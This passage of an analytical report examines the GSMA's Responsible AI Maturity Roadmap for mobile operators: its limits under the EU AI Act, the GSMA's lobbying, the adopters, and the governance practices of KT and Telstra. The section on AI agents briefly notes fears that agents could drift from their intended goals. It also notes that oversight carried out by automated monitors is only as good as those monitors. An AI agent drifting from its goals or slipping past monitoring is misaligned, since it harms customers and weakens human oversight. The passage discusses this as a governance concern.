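A high maturity level gives an operator no legal presumption of conformity. Under the Act, a high-risk system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the EU lists them in its Official Journal. The Roadmap is a trade association's guide to running a company, so it cannot have this effect. The GSMA does not claim otherwise, and it marks several of its slides as not being legal advice. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create the presumption either, and nor do the codes of practice that the Act provides for, as the European Parliament and Council noted when they amended the Act.

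The way the Roadmap grades compliance could still mislead operators. In the *Step-by-Step Guide*, the GSMA expects an operator working towards Evolving to identify the relevant laws and begin to align with them. It expects a framework covering all applicable requirements only when the operator is working towards Performing. An operator could therefore meet a target of Evolving while still breaking the law.

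The term "high-risk" could also cause confusion. Under *Best Practice Tools*, the operator decides which uses are high-risk and can grant exceptions for them, but it cannot grant exceptions from the EU AI Act.

Several of the Roadmap's steps do make compliance easier:

- **The use case registry** shows the operator which systems it has to classify. An operator in the EU would do well to add two columns to the GSMA's basic template, for the system's category under the Act and for whether the company is its provider or deployer.
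- **The risk process** gives the operator a point at which to spot a high-risk use before launch. Some of the work may count twice, because the amended Act lets a deployer reuse relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment.
- **Contract clauses** can secure the instructions, logs and technical information that the operator needs from a supplier. If the operator is itself the provider of a high-risk system, the Act requires a written agreement on such matters with the companies that supply its components.
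- **Training** helps with the duty to support AI literacy among staff, which applies to all AI systems and not only high-risk ones. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, and companies no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy.

### The GSMA's position on the Act

The GSMA has supported the Act's general approach while trying to keep operators' own systems off the high-risk list. It set out its first position with ETNO, the association of European telecoms operators now called Connect Europe, in the *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The two associations welcomed risk-based rules but warned that the high-risk duties could be "costly and excessive". They objected, for example, to having to keep technical documentation for ten years.

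They also argued that the list should distinguish between uses within the same area, since a chatbot that gives job applicants information is very different from one that makes recruitment decisions. This was a good point, and the final Act partly addresses it by exempting narrow and preparatory tasks.

GSMA and ETNO (2023) said that operators' AI in critical digital infrastructure should not "as a rule" be classed as high-risk. The GSMA went further in its *Policy Guide*, published a month after the Roadmap, saying the EU "must ensure" that uses specific to mobile operators are excluded. In the same passage, it cited the industry's ethical principles as evidence of its commitment to responsible AI. The industry therefore uses its voluntary principles to argue for lighter regulation as well as to guide its own staff.

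Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) welcomed the Commission's proposed delay and asked for more. They wanted the high-risk duties to start one year after the standards were ready, with a single cut-off date of August 2028. Lawmakers agreed to a delay but set fixed dates, and they kept the earlier date for the uses that matter most to operators.

The case for excluding routine network management is fairly strong, since a system that predicts traffic on a mast makes no decisions about anyone's rights. The Commission's draft gives operators most of what they wanted on this point. Excluding handset credit would be much harder to justify, because a wrongful refusal harms the customer just as much whether it comes from a phone company or a bank.

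## Who has adopted it, and what is known of its use and reception?

Twenty-four operators have adopted the Roadmap. Nineteen had signed up when the GSMA launched it in September 2024, and five more had joined by the time the GSMA reported on 2025.

| Region | Adopters at launch | Later adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and Türkiye | BT, Deutsche Telekom, KPN, Orange, Telefónica, Telenor, Telia, TIM, Turkcell, Vodafone | |
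| Asia-Pacific | Axiata, Globe, Singtel, Telstra, True | China Unicom, KT |
| Middle East and Africa | du, e&, MTN, stc | |
| Latin America | | América Móvil, Telecom Argentina |
| Emerging markets in several regions | | VEON |

Some of the world's largest operators are not among the adopters, including China Mobile, China Telecom, AT&T, Verizon, Japan's KDDI, and India's Reliance Jio and Bharti Airtel. Mobile Europe's *GSMA launches responsible AI maturity roadmap for telcos* called the Chinese operators "conspicuous by their absence" at the launch and expressed hope that they would join later, but of the three big Chinese operators, only China Unicom has done so.

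The GSMA names all 19 launch operators in its own release, so 19 is the figure to use, though some reports give 18. Capacity Media's *GSMA launches responsible AI roadmap with 18 MNOs* (mobile network operators) doesn't list the 18. Capacity Media most likely worked from an early version of the press release, written before the last operator signed up. More than one version did circulate. The release on the GSMA's website credits McKinsey and a group of operators with the insights behind the Roadmap, while the text that DCNN Magazine printed mentions only McKinsey.

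### What adopters commit to

According to the GSMA's launch release, the operators committed to using the Roadmap to monitor and improve how responsibly they use AI. The GSMA's published material sets no deadline for a first assessment and no minimum level, and it doesn't oblige adopters to report their results. It also doesn't describe how an operator could be removed from the list of adopters. The release doesn't clearly distinguish between committing to use the Roadmap and using it. It says that 19 operators have committed to using the Roadmap, then refers readers to a list of those "already using it".

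The GSMA's Roadmap page includes a statement from each adopter, and the companies promise different things. Telstra says it is adopting the Roadmap as part of its "governance toolkit", and KT intends to implement it gradually. China Unicom praises it as guidance for the industry but doesn't say that it will use it. True Corporation promises the most, saying that by adopting the Roadmap it commits to "upholding the highest international standards". It announced its adoption alongside the GSMA's head for Asia Pacific, describing it as a first in Thailand. But an adopter can be at the Foundational level, with a page of principles and a spreadsheet of AI applications, so adoption alone doesn't commit a company to the highest standards.

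The list gives no dates, and some of it is outdated. It still quotes José María Álvarez-Pallete as Telefónica's chief executive, although Marc Murtra had taken over by February 2025. The GSMA doesn't say whether adopters have to renew their commitment.

### Did a whole sector commit?

Twenty-four of the GSMA's more than 750 operator members, about 3%, have adopted the roadmap, up from the original 19. That is too few to support the GSMA's description of the launch as the first time "a whole sector" had committed to a common approach to AI.

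Many of the adopters are groups that run networks in several countries, so counting companies understates their importance. Vodafone, MTN and América Móvil each serve far more people than a typical member. The adopters' share of the world's mobile customers must therefore be well above 3%, but it is still far from 100%, since China Mobile alone has about a billion customers and the two biggest Indian operators have hundreds of millions each.

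The GSMA's own board of large operators is a fairer test of adoption. Of the 25 operators the GSMA lists on the board for 2025–2026, nine have not adopted the Roadmap. They are the seven large companies already named, Liberty Global and Ethio Telecom. Bharti Airtel's absence from the adopters is the most surprising, since its executive vice chairman, Gopal Vittal, chairs the GSMA. All five operators that joined after the launch have seats on the board, so the Roadmap's growth has come entirely from companies close to the association.

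An operator that is not on the list of adopters may still govern its AI well, perhaps under its own framework. The numbers show that a group of large operators, mostly European and Asian, have chosen the Roadmap, but it is not an industry standard.

### Published results

Very little is public about what adopters found when they assessed themselves. In the responsible AI section of its annual report, the GSMA gives the number of adopters but no scores, average level, or number that have completed an assessment. It does give such figures for other programmes in the same report, where it says that around 70% of the safeguards agreed in its anti-scam initiative are in place or committed, and that 16 operators took part in a pilot of a gender inclusion self-assessment tool, which led to published findings in December 2025. The GSMA could presumably pool the Roadmap's results in the same way.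 Operators need such figures to compare themselves with an industry average, which is part of the method.

A search for adopters' scores, pilots and outside checks found one published result, from the South Korean operator KT. Other adopters may have published results in their annual or sustainability reports, but if so, those results have attracted little notice.

KT's results come from an interview with its chief responsible AI officer, Soonmin Bae, in GSMA's *Advancing Responsible AI*. KT rated itself Advanced on principles, executive leadership and regulatory alignment, and Performing on risk strategy and on tools for managing responsible AI. Its monitoring is also below Advanced because it doesn't yet have an automated system that can detect subtle risks in real time. The interview does not give all 20 levels or an overall average.

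Bae's explanation of the lower rating for risk strategy is the most informative part. She said KT had defined its risks and put measures in place, but to reach the top level it would have to show that those measures worked in varied situations over time. That is a stricter test than the Roadmap's, which relies mostly on documents as evidence. Her case for the top rating on regulation is weaker. She cites KT's part in discussions with the government about South Korea's AI law, which shows engagement with lawmakers but not compliance.

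The assessment also led to changes. KT brought in several teams as evaluators to make the result fairer, and Bae says this spread awareness of responsible AI inside the company. After the assessment, KT worked with its human resources department to make AI ethics training, which had been optional for most staff, compulsory for everyone from October 2025. More than 5,300 employees had already taken it by then. KT also worked with its procurement office on how it deals with partners. This is the best available evidence that the Roadmap can change what an operator does, though it comes from the person in charge of the programme, in an interview published by the Roadmap's owner. KT was also already moving in this direction before the Roadmap's launch, having set up a responsible AI centre in April 2024.

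KT graded itself, and it put several items one level below the top. The GSMA says in the interview that the tool is "designed solely for internal use". Yet the Korean news site Digital Today wrote that the GSMA evaluates companies in four stages and that KT achieved the top grade in the 2025 assessment. A reader of that report would reasonably think that an outside body had examined the company.

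According to Digital Today, KT's AI model Mideum K 2.0 Base was the first in South Korea to obtain version 2.0 of a reliability certificate from the Telecommunications Technology Association. The certificate is unrelated to the Roadmap. A customer who wants to know whether KT's AI is reliable would learn more from the certificate than from the maturity level, because an outside body issued it and it concerns a particular model.

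### How Telstra governs its AI

Telstra, one of the Roadmap's five champions, has not published a maturity level, but the *Lighthouse Case Study* (2026) from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney describes the company's practice in some detail. The study quotes only Chris Dolman, Telstra's principal for data and AI risk and ethics, so it is best read as a description made with the company's help rather than an audit.

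An employee who wants to introduce an AI system at Telstra answers yes-or-no questions in plain English on a single online platform. The answers determine whether the system counts as high or low impact. Telstra dropped a medium class because it caused confusion. Every system goes into a register that all staff can see, which helps teams avoid building the same thing twice. High-impact systems go to the AI Risk Oversight Council for approval. The AI risk team checks the low-impact entries once a month, so a wrongly classified system could go unnoticed for several weeks.

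The council replaced an earlier one that had become slow and inconsistent and was duplicating other departments' work. The old council met every two weeks and reviewed early ideas together with nearly finished projects, sometimes without reaching a decision. The new one meets weekly and separates informal advice from formal approval. It has added members from human resources and customer experience. It no longer repeats the privacy and cyber security reviews and only confirms that the responsible teams have done them.

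Telstra employees could not get a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, until they had finished a course on the tool and another on responsible AI. More than 18,000 completed the training. This is a clever way to reach the people most likely to use AI, though completing a course does not show that anyone works differently afterwards.

The register, the council and the training all have counterparts in the Roadmap, but the study never mentions it. Telstra already had an AI risk council when the GSMA's Playbook appeared in January 2022. The case therefore shows that an adopter does the kind of thing the Roadmap recommends, but not that the Roadmap caused it to. Telstra's practices may well have influenced the Roadmap instead, since the company helped to write it.

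Telstra's own account, in the responsible AI section of its *Bigger Picture 2026 Report* (2026), is similar. It says the company takes part in GSMA working groups but does not name the Roadmap. Telstra reports about 100 live uses of AI and aims for "top quartile AI maturity" by its 2030 financial year, but does not say on which scale or compared with whom. It also says that the council reviews "medium-high impact" uses, although the Human Technology Institute had reported a few months earlier that the medium class no longer existed. The wording may just be out of date, but the boundary matters because it determines which systems the council reviews.

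Telstra's report describes SmartFix, a system that looks for faults on customers' fixed internet connections and starts repairs before they notice anything. It made about 4 million automated repairs in the year to June 2026 and, by Telstra's count, prevented around 1.4 million potential disruptions. An operator that lets AI act on its customers' services in this way is at the highest stage of ambition, Transforming, which suggests that Telstra's target level under the GSMA's method should be Advanced. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has reached that level. By contrast, the same report gives Telstra's greenhouse gas emissions to the tonne, with limited assurance from the auditor Deloitte.

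### The Oslo forum

At the Oslo forum in November 2025, executives from eight European groups compared how they govern AI day to day. All the groups except Liberty Global were adopters of the roadmap. The GSMA, which ran the forum with Telenor, published its account on 16 February 2026.

The GSMA says the Roadmap anchored the discussions, but the participants found that no two of them apply governance in the same way. Fourteen months after the launch, even the Roadmap's keenest supporters did not yet share the common approach the GSMA had announced. The participants did not treat this as a failure, and adopted the phrase "copy with pride" for borrowing each other's methods.

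They agreed more on priorities. They wanted a faster process for low-risk uses of AI and a slower one for sensitive uses, much like Telstra's two classes. They also worried about opaque technology from suppliers, and expected AI agents to make them more dependent on specialised outside companies. Their answer was to keep checking suppliers after the contract is signed and to train buyers to judge more than cost and capability. They accepted that an operator remains responsible for how it uses AI, whoever built it.

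### AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and decides for itself what to do next. An operator's agent might read a complaint about a bill, look up the account, issue a refund and move the customer to another tariff. If it picked the wrong tariff for thousands of people, the fault could lie with the team that deployed it, the company that supplied the underlying model, or whoever gave it access to the billing system. The executives in Oslo asked who is responsible in such cases. They also worried that agents might drift from their intended goals and that operators would no longer know how decisions are made.

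Emilie Sirvent-Hien of Orange called AI agents both the biggest opportunity and the biggest risk, and wanted responsible AI reinvented for them. Her company is another of the Roadmap's champions.

The forum's participants insisted on human oversight, but they also expected to need automated monitoring, because large numbers of agents would act too fast for people to follow. If software watches the agents, the people in charge see only what it flags, so their oversight depends on how good the monitoring is. The GSMA's account does not describe how an operator should test it.

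The Roadmap probably does not need to be "reinvented" for agents. An operator using them still has to decide who is accountable, limit what each system can reach, and rehearse what to do when one fails, and the Roadmap already covers this in general terms. It fits less well where it treats AI as a list of separate applications, each with an owner and a purpose. Employees can now build small AI tools themselves, so the list may grow faster than anyone can review it. Telstra has already run into this problem. According to the Human Technology Institute, Telstra plans to approve types of use in advance, with set limits, so that staff can build tools of those types without a separate review for each. Telstra is still working out how to govern agents.

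The GSMA held an hour-long session based on the Roadmap at its Barcelona trade show on 3 March 2026. In the session description, MWC Barcelona's *From Principles to Practice*, it said that AI agents were making mature practice more urgent. It promised accounts from operators at different maturity levels, including where companies get stuck, and a discussion of how to share accountability with suppliers.

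The GSMA does not yet appear to have revised the Roadmap itself for AI agents. Its page for the tool still shows the four levels and five dimensions from 2024 and does not mention agents. The October 2025 update of *Best Practice Tools* came a month before the Oslo forum, so it cannot reflect what the operators said there.

### Press reception and adopters' praise

Most of the press coverage dates from the launch and mainly repeats the press release. Total Telecom and Capacity Media reported the roadmap neutrally, as did The Guardian Nigeria, whose article *GSMA unveils AI initiative to unlock $680b revenue* led with the revenue figure.

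Telecoms.com was more sceptical in its article *The GSMA’s AI ‘maturity roadmap’ claims to guide telcos towards responsible adoption* (2024). It argued that a roadmap is only useful if somebody knows where the roads go, and doubted that even the companies building the most advanced AI know what its effects will be in the coming decades, "let alone what ethical posture to assume ahead of time". Still, it thought it was probably good that operators were considering the question.

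This objection only partly applies, because the Roadmap doesn't predict what AI will do to society. It calls for an operator to keep track of its systems, monitor them and plan for failures, which is most useful when the future is uncertain. But the article was right that guidance written in 2024 might date quickly, as the discussion of agents in Oslo showed 14 months later.

Mobile Europe joked that responsible AI alliances, roadmaps and tools were now as certain as death and taxes, but it thought the GSMA's roadmap "may have more legs than most" because 19 operators had signed up. Judged by numbers, that guess has held up. The list of operators has grown, and the GSMA still promotes the tool two years later.

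Mobile Europe wrote that part of AI's financial benefit to operators would come from "delivering more services with fewer people", and Telecoms.com mentioned predictions of large job losses. None of the 24 adopters' statements on the GSMA's page mentions job losses, though Telstra says in its own report that it is too early to know exactly how AI may affect its workforce.

The adopters' published statements are all favourable. Telenor calls the Roadmap "an important blueprint", Telstra finds it "valuable and practical", and KPN says that good controls let it "accelerate with confidence". The GSMA collected and published these statements, and at least seven of the companies say they helped develop the Roadmap. In the statements, no company mentions a shortcoming, gives its maturity level or describes a specific change it made because of the Roadmap. The statements are good evidence that senior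 people were willing to endorse the Roadmap publicly, but they provide little evidence that it works.
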